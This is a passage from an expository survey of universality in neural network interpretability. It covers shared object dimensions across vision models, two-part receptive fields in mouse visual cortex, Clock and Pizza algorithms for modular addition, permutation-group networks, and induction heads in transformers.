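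Still, this bias probably can't explain everything. A dictionary cannot rebuild one model's activations from another's if the necessary information is missing, as with the two XOR networks from the first section. And arbitrarily paired features would be unlikely to transfer a class between models. The shared features are best treated as candidates and tested individually. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), which applies a similar joint dictionary to language models, likewise describes the method as a first step that needs rigorous validation by other means.

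### What 162 models have in common

Another way to avoid the problem is to analyse each model separately, then look for matches. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) did this for 162 models, including convolutional networks and transformers. They showed each model 22,248 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object and recorded the activations in its second-to-last layer. They then calculated how similar the activations were for every pair of photographs, and broke the table of similarities down into 50 dimensions. Each dimension gives every photograph a weight of zero or more. One dimension might give high weights to all the animals, and another to everything red.

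They then paired the dimensions of each model one to one with those of every other model. The universality of dimension k in model m is its average agreement with its partners:

universality(m, k) = (1/161) · Σ cos²(w_k, w_k′)

The sum runs over the other 161 models, w_k is the dimension's list of weights, and w_k′ is the list for its partner. Mahner and colleagues corrected the score so that 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means the dimension recurs perfectly.

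The scores ranged from almost zero to 0.54. Repeated runs on a single model agree only up to about 0.84, so the most universal dimension reached 64% of the attainable maximum. Untrained networks scored close to the minimum, which indicates that the agreement comes from training and not from the photographs or the method.

Raters could usually tell what a universal dimension represented by looking at its top photographs. They found no recognisable theme in 4% of the most universal dimensions, compared with 78% of the least universal. Eighty percent of the most universal dimensions represented a kind of object, alone or together with a visual property. This is consistent with the findings on curves, because these dimensions came from the second-to-last layer, just before the network classifies the object. Dimensions in earlier layers were less about objects, but the more universal ones were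 still easier to interpret.

Mahner and colleagues examined architecture, training objective, training data, model size and accuracy, and found that no single one of these factors explained why some dimensions recur. They also found that the dimensions specific to one model contribute as much to its pattern of similarities as the universal ones do. A researcher who studied only the features that recur and make sense to people would therefore miss a large part of what each model represents.

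Models with more universal dimensions also better predicted human similarity judgements and activity in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a late stage of visual processing. This suggests that biological vision shares some of the same structure. But the correlation is between whole representations, and two systems can group animals together even if they compute "animal" in quite different ways.

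### A similar detector in the mouse

Olah and colleagues had proposed a more specific test in 2020. If researchers used artificial networks to predict a feature unknown in biology, and then found it there, this would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality. Curve detectors could not provide this evidence, because neuroscientists already believed that animals have them. But some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate.

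*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026) has since reported something very like them in the primary visual cortex, the first stage of visual processing in the cortex. Textbooks describe two main kinds of neuron in this area. Simple cells respond to an edge between light and dark at one angle and one exact position, while complex cells respond to an edge at one angle even if its position shifts slightly.

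Looking for other kinds would ideally involve trying millions of images on each neuron, which is impossible with a live animal, so Ding and colleagues built a "digital twin" of the neurons. They showed an awake mouse, its head held still, 5,100 photographs for half a second each while a microscope recorded thousands of neurons. Overnight, they trained convolutional networks to predict the recorded responses. All the neurons shared three convolutional layers, and each had its own readout from them. Other parts of the model accounted for eye movements, running speed and pupil size. On photographs not used in training, the median noise-adjusted correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.71 across 33,714 neurons from 14 mice.

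To find out what each neuron responds to, the team first used the twin to generate the single image that excited the neuron most, much as in feature visualisation. They then generated 20 images that were as different from one another as possible while each still produced at least 85% of the best image's response in the twin. The features shared by all 20 images are those the neuron needs to respond strongly, and the differences between the images show which changes it tolerates. For simulated simple cells, the procedure gave 20 nearly identical striped patches. For simulated complex cells, the stripes shifted position, as expected.

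Many of the real neurons fitted neither description. Their receptive field (the area of the visual field to which a neuron responds) had a fixed part, which responded only to a particular pattern in a particular place, and a flexible part, which responded to any piece of a particular texture. *How mice see* (University of Göttingen, 2026) gives the mouth and nose on a face as an example for the fixed part and a bird's plumage as an example for the flexible part. In about three quarters of the neurons, the flexible part was tuned to finer detail than the fixed part, so these neurons respond to high frequencies on one side and low frequencies on the other.

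Because the twin is a convolutional network, the two-part structure could have belonged to the twin and not to the mouse. To test this, the team showed the mice the images the next day and recorded from the same neurons. In 500 neurons from eight mice, the varied images produced 75% of the best image's response on average, not far below the predicted 85%. Similarity to the best image was not enough to produce such strong responses, since photographs that were closer to it, pixel by pixel, than the varied images produced only 63% of the varied images' response. Random alterations of the best image produced 55%.

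A simple classifier used the activity of the surrounding neurons to tell which of two varied images a mouse was seeing, with a median accuracy of 80%. This suggests that the varied images did not all look the same to the mice, despite their poor eyesight.

The team also tested the division into two parts by building images that kept the fixed part of the best image and filled the rest with random pieces of a texture optimised for the neuron. In live mice, these images produced 86% of the response to the varied images, whereas images made entirely of texture produced 31%. Both parts were necessary, as blanking out the fixed part of the best image reduced the response to 74% and blanking out the flexible part reduced it to 33%. Twins with a different architecture led to similar images, and electrode recordings gave similar results to microscope recordings.

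The evidence that these neurons detect object boundaries is less direct because it comes from the twin. Ding and colleagues took photographs of birds and replaced the bird and the background with striped patterns, keeping the bird's outline. The twin predicted that 99% of the neurons would respond most strongly to an image with a boundary. In that image, the two patterns differed only in frequency for 39% of the neurons, only in angle for 22%, and in both for 38%. Most simulated simple and complex cells responded most strongly to a single pattern with no boundary.

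### A match of features, not yet of circuits

Ding and colleagues note the close parallel with high-low frequency detectors and suggest that artificial and biological vision may share this way of detecting boundaries. They made a stronger claim in the abstract of an earlier version, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2025). There they wrote that similar patterns strongly activate some units in artificial networks, and took this as a sign of universal visual representations. The published abstract omits that sentence.

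The result comes close to what Olah and colleagues had in mind. The artificial detectors were found first, but the mouse study used a procedure that generates whatever excites a neuron, so it was not a search for those detectors. In 2020, Olah and colleagues thanked Sophia Sanborn, a co-author of the mouse study, for discussing the links between their work and neuroscience. That contact may have made the parallel easier to recognise, but it could hardly have affected how live neurons responded to the images.

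The mouse neurons, however, are more selective about texture than the detectors in InceptionV1. When the team replaced a neuron's preferred texture with one that suited another neuron, the response fell to 74%, so the response depends on the particular texture, not just on the presence of fine detail. The mouse neurons also tolerate shifts in one part of the receptive field but not in the other, an asymmetry that nobody has described in the InceptionV1 detectors.

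The mouse study does not compare the brain's wiring with the model's. InceptionV1 builds its detectors from separate fine-texture and coarse-texture neurons, but a brain could build them from neurons that already respond to a change of frequency in one direction. Researchers could not tell which method a brain used from the detector's responses alone.

Ding and colleagues examined some connections between neurons to test whether neurons tolerate more variation than the neurons that feed them. They used MICrONS, a dataset that combines recordings from more than 75,000 mouse neurons with a map of their connections made by electron microscopy. Among 706 connected pairs, the receiving neuron's tolerance score was 0.16 higher than the sending neuron's on average, on a scale where a typical simple cell is at 0 and a typical complex cell is at 1. The difference was 0.14 for pairs that ran close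 together without connecting. This supports the old idea that the cortex builds tolerance in stages, although the effect is small and all the connections came from 19 sending neurons.

To show that the mouse has the same circuit as InceptionV1, researchers would have to identify the inputs to a single two-part neuron and find that fine-texture neurons excite it on one side and coarse-texture neurons on the other. Ding and colleagues expect more complete connection maps to let them test how several input neurons together produce the two-part response.

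## Small networks trained on modular addition and group multiplication

In addition modulo p, a network receives two whole numbers between 0 and p − 1 and has to give the remainder when their sum is divided by p, as on a clock, where 3 hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Researchers can list possible algorithms for this task and check networks against them, whereas they have no such list when comparing vision models. They also know every correct answer, and for p = 113 they can test a network on all 113² = 12,769 possible inputs. The networks are small enough to train by the hundred, so researchers can count how often each solution appears.

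### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons on 30% of the pairs for p = 113. The network soon answered every training question correctly but did badly on the rest. Its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. This delayed jump is called grokking.

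By then the network was treating addition as rotation. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Place each number on a circle. The number a goes to the angle w_k·a, where w_k = 2πk/p, and the network stores the cosine and sine of that angle. The whole number k, the frequency, says how many times the numbers from 0 to p − 1 wind around the circle.
2. Find the angle of the sum, w_k(a+b). It equals α + β, where α = w_k·a and β = w_k·b, and two identities from trigonometry give its cosine and sine:
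 cos(α + β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β
 sin(α + β) = sin α · cos β + cos α · sin β
3. Compare that angle with the angle of every possible answer c:
 cos(w_k(a+b−c)) = cos(w_k(a+b))·cos(w_k c) + sin(w_k(a+b))·sin(w_k c)
4. Add up the results for a few frequencies k. The total is the logit for c.

The third step doesn't require multiplying the inputs again, because cos(w_k c) and sin(w_k c) are fixed numbers for each c, and the network can store them as weights in its last layer. The resulting cosine, cos(w_k(a + b − c)), reaches its maximum of 1 when c equals a + b modulo p.

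Take p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5, so that the right answer is 8 − 7 = 1. With k = 1, the number 3 sits at about 154° and 5 at about 257°. Together they make 411°, which is one full turn plus 51°, and 51° is the angle of the number 1. The scores for each possible answer are:

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
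| k = 2 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| k = 3 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With k = 1 alone, the right answer scores highest, but its neighbours 0 and 2 score not far below it. Different wrong answers score high at each frequency, so adding the scores from all three frequencies gives every wrong answer a total of −0.5.

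With a larger p, a single frequency is much less reliable. For p = 113 and k = 14, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998, almost as high as the right answer. At k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely relied on five of the 56 available frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

The evidence for this account comes from the weights, the activations and ablations. The map from neurons to logits consists almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The remainder is less than 0.55% of the map's size. A sum of five cosines explains 95% of the variance in the logits. Nanda and colleagues found that removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits sharply increased the loss (the error that training minimises). Removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest was mostly noise.

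The products in the second step are harder to explain, because a neuron adds its inputs and cannot multiply them directly. Nanda and colleagues traced part of the multiplication to the attention heads. In two of the four heads, the attention score and the information it scales were both waves of the same frequency, so multiplying them produced the kind of terms used in the identities.

They then examined four more seeds of the same design. All four used the algorithm, but with different frequencies:

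| Network | Frequencies |
|---|---|
| Main network | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

No frequency appears in more than two of the five networks. This is only weak evidence against strong universality, because for a prime p, changing the frequency is little more than renaming the numbers. If every number x is renamed 2x modulo p, correct sums stay correct, because 2a + 2b = 2(a + b), and a circuit with frequency 2 becomes one with frequency 1. The task therefore favors no frequency over another, and the choice is as arbitrary as the order of neurons in a layer. But the networks also differed in how many frequencies they used, from three to five, and renaming cannot account for that difference.

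Because Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could also follow it through training. They measured how well the network performed with only the frequencies it used at the end of training, and how well it performed without them. The network memorised the training answers for the first 1,400 passes. From then until about pass 9,400, the rotation circuit grew while accuracy on unseen pairs barely changed. That accuracy then jumped as weight decay, which favours small weights, removed the memorised answers. All five networks finished memorising at about the same time but went through the later phases at different times. Barez and colleagues regard grokking as the setting in which researchers have most fully demonstrated this way of tracking a circuit.

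### Clock and Pizza

Five networks of one design can't show whether a different design would reach the same algorithm. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested this with p = 59. Model B was a standard one-layer transformer. Model A was the same but had constant attention scores, so it could not use attention to multiply. Both models learned the task perfectly and represented the numbers as points on circles.

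Zhong and colleagues called the algorithm above the Clock and proposed that Model A used another, the Pizza. It takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle:

midpoint = cos(w_k(a−b)/2) · (cos(w_k(a+b)/2), sin(w_k(a+b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line it is. The factor in front can be negative, which puts the midpoint on the far side of the centre, and so the network needs a calculation that ignores the side. Absolute values provide one, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. They are also easy to build from neurons, because |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). The two algorithms then give different logits:

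Clock: cos(w_k(a+b−c))

Pizza: |cos(w_k(a−b)/2)| · cos(w_k(a+b−c))

The extra factor makes the Pizza's score for the right answer depend on how far apart the two inputs are. With p = 7 and k = 1, the sums 4 + 4, 0 + 1, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 all equal 1 modulo 7. The Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 in every case, whereas the Pizza gives it 1, 0.90, 0.62 and 0.22. The worst case is when the inputs are opposite each other, because their midpoint is then the centre of the circle whatever their sum. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 7 have their midpoint at the centre, and so do 2 and 8, although the pairs add up to 8 and 10.

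Zhong and colleagues used two measures to tell the algorithms apart. Gradient symmetricity compares how the logits respond to small changes in the first input's position and in the second's. The Pizza only uses the sum of the two positions, so the responses match and the measure is close to 100%. The Clock multiplies one position by the other, so the response to a depends on b. The second measure, distance irrelevance, is a ratio:

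q = (average spread of the correct logit among pairs with the same a − b) / (its spread over all pairs)

where spread means standard deviation. A Pizza has a low q, because a − b accounts for most of the variation. Model A had a gradient symmetricity of 99.37% and a q of 0.17, while Model B had 33.36% and 0.85.

"The Clock and the Pizza" also tests the networks with one circle at a time. The Pizza formula then explained about 99% of the variance in Model A's logits, and the Clock formula about 75%. With a single circle, Model A's overall accuracy was 32.8%, and it dropped to zero at particular values of a − b, as the Pizza formula predicts. Using three circles together raised overall accuracy to 91.4%. In the full network, other circles therefore compensate at the values of a − b where one circle fails.

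To see what determines whether a network learns the Clock or the Pizza, Zhong and colleagues trained transformers that mixed constant and ordinary attention. Networks with mostly ordinary attention tended to learn the Clock and those with mostly constant attention the Pizza, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed more ordinary attention to learn the Clock. But the design did not fully determine the result, because a very wide transformer with ordinary attention also learned a Pizza after several tries.

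Many networks fitted neither description. Number embeddings counted as circular in only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task, and in 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some networks arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve. But the criterion for circularity was strict. Each main direction in the embedding had to be almost a pure wave, so a network made entirely of waves could fail if one direction mixed two frequencies.

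### One abstract algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one procedure. They relate it to the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a calculation modulo a large number can be replaced with several modulo its factors. For instance, 91 = 7 × 13, so a number modulo 91 is fixed by its remainders modulo 7 and 13. The numbers with remainder 3 modulo 7 are 3, 10, 17 and so on, and those with remainder 10 modulo 13 are 10, 23, 36 and so on. The only number below 91 on both lists is 10. Each list is a coset, a set of numbers that share a remainder.

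A wave can pick out cosets. For addition modulo 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every six numbers, so its value depends only on the remainder modulo 6. A prime modulus has no smaller factors except 1, but a wave still groups numbers loosely. With p = 7 and k = 2, the wave is positive at 3, 0 and 4 and negative elsewhere. These numbers are neighbours when counting in steps of 4 (3, then 7 = 0, then 4). McCracken and colleagues call such a run an approximate coset. In their abstract algorithm, each frequency supplies neurons that respond to different approximate cosets containing the answer. The last layer combines these neurons to find the one number that is in all of those approximate cosets.

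They also derived how many frequencies this takes. If a network uses m randomly chosen frequencies for addition modulo n, then with probability at least ρ the right answer leads every wrong one by more than δm, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For n = 113, ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 3.9, so four frequencies are enough, which is in line with the three to five that Nanda and colleagues found. For a modulus ten times as large, six are enough.

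McCracken and colleagues tested the account on transformers and MLPs with one to four layers, varying the modulus, the seed and the training settings. In the first layer, before the ReLU, most neurons closely followed a sum of one wave in a and one in b. Replacing neurons with fitted waves preserved accuracy in a large share of the settings, although later layers of transformers also needed waves in a + b. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, as predicted. One-layer MLPs without a trainable embedding, however, learned every available frequency. Adding an embedding or a second layer reduced these to a handful, but McCracken and colleagues could not explain why.

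McCracken and colleagues first expected networks to use the exact theorem when the modulus has factors. Networks trained on addition modulo 66 did prefer frequencies that give exact cosets. But many learned only one such frequency alongside others that gave no exact cosets, and the neurons for both kinds of frequency looked alike. The researchers then widened their hypothesis to include approximate cosets.

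Part of the wider claim is true by definition. An approximate coset can be a run of any length, so any neuron that follows a single wave must fire on one. The experiments support the two parts that could have been false, that neurons follow waves across many network designs and that the number of frequencies grows slowly. A network that solved the task without waves would be a counterexample, and the line-shaped embeddings that Zhong and colleagues found would be a natural place to look for one.

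### The shape of the first layer

An abstract algorithm could cover both the Clock and the Pizza even if they were quite different inside. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, make the more direct claim that the difference inside is mostly absent. They start from the same first-layer neurons, whose value before the ReLU is

cos(w_k a + φ) + cos(w_k b + φ′)

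where φ and φ′ shift the two waves. If the shifts are equal in every neuron, all the neurons of one frequency can be calculated from just two numbers, cos(w_k a) + cos(w_k b) and sin(w_k a) + sin(w_k b). These are the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint, doubled, and over all pairs they fill a disc. If the shifts vary independently, the neurons depend on four numbers, the cosine and sine for each input, and the pairs form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. A Clock, which would place the pairs on a single circle at this stage, cannot arise from such neurons.

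Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared transformers with constant and ordinary attention and two MLPs, one that adds the two embeddings and one that places them side by side. In both transformers and the adding MLP, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variance in one frequency's neurons, so the shape is a disc. The MLP with side-by-side embeddings needed four directions, so its shape is a torus. For this comparison, they used the Clock and Pizza transformers that Zhong and colleagues had published, so the disc in the supposed Clock can't be the result of different training settings.

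For a larger comparison, they recorded which pair of inputs made each neuron fire most strongly. The total is 703 networks in the main text, but 703 of each design in the appendix. In the transformers and the adding MLP, most neurons peaked where a and b were equal or close, as matching shifts would produce. On a measure that is zero for identical distributions, the two transformers' distributions were about 0.02 to 0.03 apart, and each was 0.17 to 0.21 from that of the MLP with side-by-side embeddings. In a separate analysis, they counted the holes in the shapes formed by the activations, using 100 seeds for each model. The results for the two transformers were also nearly identical at every depth from one to three layers.

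These results conflict only partly with those of Nanda and colleagues, who described the neurons with products of waves. Nanda and colleagues fitted the neurons after the ReLU, while the later studies fitted them before it, and applying a ReLU to a sum of two waves creates products of those waves. The remaining disagreement is over how much multiplication attention has already done. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe attention as a weak nonlinearity that affects a few neurons.

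The two transformers share a first-layer shape but still differ in how their logits respond to the inputs. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated two older measures, gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance, many individual networks overlapped, and neither measure could always tell the designs apart. They describe the distance between the transformers as small, but for gradient symmetricity it was 0.78, which their own table rates as a very strong difference. For distance irrelevance, it was only 0.21.

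The unification is partly a finding and partly a coarser description. The published Clock model contains a disc where Zhong and colleagues' account predicted a circle, and the networks all rely on a few waves. Calling every network an instance of the approximate remainder theorem is coarser because it leaves out details that affect behaviour. Unlike the Pizza formula, the abstract algorithm does not predict which sums a network will get wrong when it is reduced to one circle.

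The torus also makes it harder to claim that the networks share a single geometry. A disc places 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 at the same point, which doesn't affect the answer because their sums are equal, while a torus keeps them apart. One can therefore calculate the disc from the torus but not the torus from the disc. To account for this, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues suggest that networks learn either a universal shape or a linear projection of it. This is a form of weak universality, but it is still fairly specific because a circle at the first layer would have contradicted it.

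### Multiplying permutations

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them in which every step can be undone. Another is S₅, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, where multiplying two rearrangements means carrying out one after the other. In S₅, unlike in modular addition, the result depends on the order. Researchers can therefore use different groups as related tasks to test whether an algorithm carries over from one to another.

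Chughtai and colleagues generalised the rotation algorithm with representations. In mathematics, a representation ρ assigns a matrix to each element of a group so that multiplying matrices matches multiplying elements: ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). Their algorithm looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and scores each possible answer c by

tr ρ(abc⁻¹)

where c⁻¹ undoes c, and tr, the trace, is the sum of the entries on the matrix's diagonal. The trace is largest when abc⁻¹ changes nothing, which is the case when c = ab. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, each frequency is a separate representation, and the trace is 2cos(w_k(a+b−c)), so the earlier algorithm is a special case.

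For S₅, the "standard" representation uses 4×4 matrices, and its trace is the number of objects a rearrangement leaves in place, minus one. A candidate answer's score is therefore the number of the five objects it puts where the true product puts them, minus one. The right answer scores 4, and a wrong answer scores at most 2 because it can match at most three objects. The "sign" representation is a single number, +1 for rearrangements made of an even number of swaps and −1 for the others, so it can rule out only half of the answers.

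In their main network, an MLP with one hidden layer, these two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Of its 128 neurons, 119 belonged to the standard representation, seven belonged to the sign representation, and two never fired. Removing the standard representation of ab from the neurons raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Removing the separate terms for a and b made no difference.

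Chughtai and colleagues applied the same analysis to networks trained on seven groups, using two architectures and four seeds of each, and found the algorithm in all of them. This is their evidence for weak universality. The evidence against the strong version comes mainly from 50 further seeds of the MLP on S₅. Most of these networks learned two representations, usually sign and standard, but some learned more, and some learned other four- or five-dimensional ones. None learned the six-dimensional representation. Transformers consistently learned fewer representations than MLPs, despite having more parameters.

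This variation matters more than the choice of frequencies in modular addition, because the networks differ in more than how the permutations are labeled. Relabeling cannot turn a four-dimensional representation into a five-dimensional one. The networks did not learn representations at random. Chughtai and colleagues expected them to learn lower-dimensional representations more often, but found only a loose tendency to do so. The networks also learned the standard representation more often than another four-dimensional one that performs better for the same total size of weights.

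### The rival account from cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment on S₅ and S₆ (the rearrangements of six objects) and came to a different conclusion. They noticed that almost every neuron received only a few distinct values from each input, and that these values corresponded to cosets. A coset is the set formed by combining every member of a subgroup (a smaller group inside the larger one) with one fixed element. For example, the rearrangements that send object 1 to place 5 form a coset.

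The simplest case is the sign of a permutation, which is 1 for even permutations and −1 for odd ones. One neuron computes ReLU(sgn(a) − sgn(b)), which is positive only when a is even and b is odd. A second neuron computes ReLU(sgn(b) − sgn(a)), which is positive only when a is odd and b is even. The product is odd when exactly one input is odd, so one of the two neurons is active whenever the product is odd, and neither is active when it is even. Training produces the same circuit as Network A in the XOR example.

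Other neurons extend this comparison from two values to five. Suppose that b acts first and sends object 1 to place m, and that a then sends whatever is in place m′ to place 5. The product sends object 1 to place 5 exactly when m = m′. The neuron adds one of the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for m′ and subtracts the corresponding number for m. If the places match, the numbers cancel, and the neuron and its mirror image are both silent. If the places differ, one of them fires, which shows that the product does not send object 1 to place 5. Tests like this for all 25 combinations of object and place together identify any rearrangement of five objects.

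Stander and colleagues presented this as a different algorithm from the one Chughtai and colleagues had described. They reported that it took extensive effort to understand why two studies of the same network and task had reached different conclusions, and concluded that it is very hard to be confident in an interpretation even in such a simple setting.

At the level of the logits, the two accounts can be the same. Write P(g) for the 5×5 table with a 1 wherever g sends object i to place j and a 0 elsewhere. Then

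tr P(abc⁻¹) = Σ P(ab)_ij · P(c)_ij

with the sum running over all 25 combinations. The left side is the standard representation's trace plus one. The right side checks the 25 cosets one by one. Logits that fit the first description therefore also fit the second, and only the neurons can show how the network arrives at them.

### Vectors that the group rearranges

The first account, by Chughtai and colleagues, did not explain how the network multiplies matrices. They found the matrices for a and b going into the neurons and the matrix for ab coming out, but a layer of ReLUs has no obvious way to do the multiplication. They could not explain 12% of the standard neurons' variance, which they attributed to a side effect of this step.

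Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure in the weights that supplies the missing step. For each representation, the network learns a small set of vectors that the matrices only ever exchange with one another. In the standard representation of S₅ there are five, evenly spaced on a sphere in four dimensions. Each neuron is associated with a pair of these vectors, u and v, and its value before the ReLU is

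uᵀρ(a)s − sᵀρ(b)v

where s is a fixed vector shared by the whole group of neurons. Since ρ(a) and ρ(b) only exchange the five vectors, each term can take only five values, the lengths of the five vectors along s. These are the few distinct values that Stander and colleagues had noticed, and the exchange of vectors is the representation that Chughtai and colleagues had noticed. A neuron has an input of zero when the two vectors match. Its output weight is −uᵀρ(c)v, so the neurons that do fire lower the scores of wrong answers more than that of the right one.

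The same link explains another observation by Stander and colleagues, that one neuron followed a subgroup with 20 elements. This subgroup has 120/20 = 6 cosets in S₅, and the way S₅ permutes them yields a five-dimensional representation. The representation and the subgroup that a network learns, which both vary with the random seed, may therefore be two descriptions of the same outcome.

Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for a network over all 14,400 input pairs. They wrote a program that takes the network's weights, uses the explanation to build an idealised version of the network, and calculates how far the real one could depart from it. If the explanation is wrong, the guaranteed minimum is lower but still valid. The program has to be faster than trying every pair, because trying every pair would give the exact accuracy without the explanation.

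For S₅, the program ran three times faster than trying every pair, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The guarantee was weaker for the other 55%, either because the new explanation is incomplete for those networks or because the program overestimates the possible error. Wu and colleagues could not obtain any useful guarantee from the two earlier explanations alone, which is good evidence that the new one covers something essential that both had missed.

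McCracken and colleagues conjecture that approximate cosets will appear in networks trained on any group. They think Stander and colleagues' result supports this conjecture and refutes the representation account. Wu and colleagues' result casts doubt on the refutation, since the cosets they found come from representations. The evidence for the conjecture also comes from two extremes, cyclic groups with very little structure and permutation groups with a great deal, and McCracken and colleagues did not test the groups in between.

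## Induction heads in language models

Researchers can list candidate algorithms for modular addition but not for ordinary text, so they often study language models on narrow tasks with a clear right answer. One such task is continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. If "Lovelace" followed "Ada" before, it will probably follow "Ada" again. Transformers can make this prediction with two attention heads in different layers. The head in the later layer, which raises the logit for "Lovelace", is called an induction head.

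### How the two heads work together

Given the text "Ada Lovelace wrote to Babbage and Ada", with each word assumed to be one token, the model has to predict what follows the second "Ada".

A head in an early layer, the previous-token head, attends from every position to the one just before it and adds a copy of that token to the residual stream. Each position then holds two tokens, its own and the one before it:

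| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own token | Ada | Lovelace | wrote | to | Babbage | and | Ada |
| Copied from the position before | – | Ada | Lovelace | wrote | to | Babbage | and |

The induction head runs in a later layer. At position 7, it compares the current token, "Ada", with the copied tokens in the bottom row. It finds a match at position 2 and attends there. It then reads position 2's own token, "Lovelace", and raises that token's logit. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, stress that the rule works whatever the two tokens are, so the model doesn't need to have seen the pair in training.

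Separate weights control where a head looks and what it copies. Write x_i for the residual stream at position i. Leaving out a scaling factor, the head's score for position j, as seen from position i, is

score(i, j) = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j

The head turns its scores into proportions a(i, j) that add up to 1, and adds this to the stream at position i:

Σ_j a(i, j) · W_OV x_j

So the matrix W_QK determines where the head looks, and W_OV determines what it copies. Now let e(t) be the vector for token t, and let P be the matrix with which the previous-token head copies. The stream at position j is then roughly e(t_j) + P e(t_{j−1}), and the part of the score that matters for induction is

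e(t_i)ᵀ W_QK P e(t_{j−1})

The attention score for position j is large when the current token t_i equals t_{j−1}, the token before position j. If the match is at position 2 and scores 5, and the other six positions score 0, position 2 gets e⁵/(e⁵ + 6), or about 96% of the attention. The token at position j affects only what the head copies, not the score.

### Why one layer is not enough

In a one-layer model, a head's attention score can depend only on the two tokens it compares and their positions. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that this fails because "Lovelace" and the second "Ada" share no information at the start. A head could attend to the first "Ada", but it would then copy "Ada". It could also learn to attend to "Lovelace" whenever the current token is "Ada", but that would not help with a new name.

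Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) prove in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* that a one-layer model can do this task only if it is very large. Their proof uses a game in which Alice has a list of k bits, and Bob has a number i and wants to know the i-th bit. Only Alice can send a message, and because she doesn't know i, it must be at least k bits long.

The players can turn this game into an induction task. They write out Alice's bits, putting a question mark before the i-th bit and a zero before every other bit, and add a question mark at the end. The bit Bob wants follows the earlier question mark, so a model that performs induction will output it.

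In a one-layer transformer, each head's output at the last position is a weighted average over the sequence. Alice can add up the part from her bits and send Bob the total, and Bob can add the part from the symbols. With h heads, vectors of m numbers and p bits of precision, her message takes about h·m·p bits. The message needs at least k bits, so h·m·p must grow in proportion to the input length.

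This limit doesn't apply to a two-layer transformer, because its first layer mixes each bit with the symbol before it, so Alice can no longer calculate her part without knowing i. The two-layer transformer needs only a fixed number of heads and dimensions, and precision that grows logarithmically with the input length.

Two layers can also produce the same behaviour by using token positions, and Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of this in GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. In the example, the earlier head would attend from the second "Ada" to the first and copy its position, 1, to position 7. The induction head would then attend one step further on, to position 2. This requires position information in the residual stream. *Induction heads—illustrated* explains that in some models, position enters only into the attention scores, so a head cannot pass it on. Two models with induction heads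 can therefore use different algorithms to determine where those heads attend.

### Finding induction heads by their behaviour

Olsson and colleagues, who worked at the AI company Anthropic, could read the first mechanism from the weights of small models that had attention heads but no MLPs. They could not do this for models with MLPs, so they defined an induction head by its behaviour on a sequence of random tokens that repeats. The head must do two things:

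- Prefix matching: it attends to the token that came right after an earlier copy of the current token.
- Copying: its output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

Olsson and colleagues scored prefix matching by repeating a sequence of 25 random tokens four times and averaging the attention from each token to the tokens that had followed its earlier occurrences. Random tokens rule out heads that have only learned which words tend to go together. To score copying, they measured the share of a head's total logit increase that went to the attended token.

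High prefix-matching scores are common. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports scores between 0.87 and 0.98 in eight small open models, where a random head would score about 0.01. Olsson and colleagues found that behavioural scores agreed well with measures taken from the weights in small models without MLPs, where they could compare the two.

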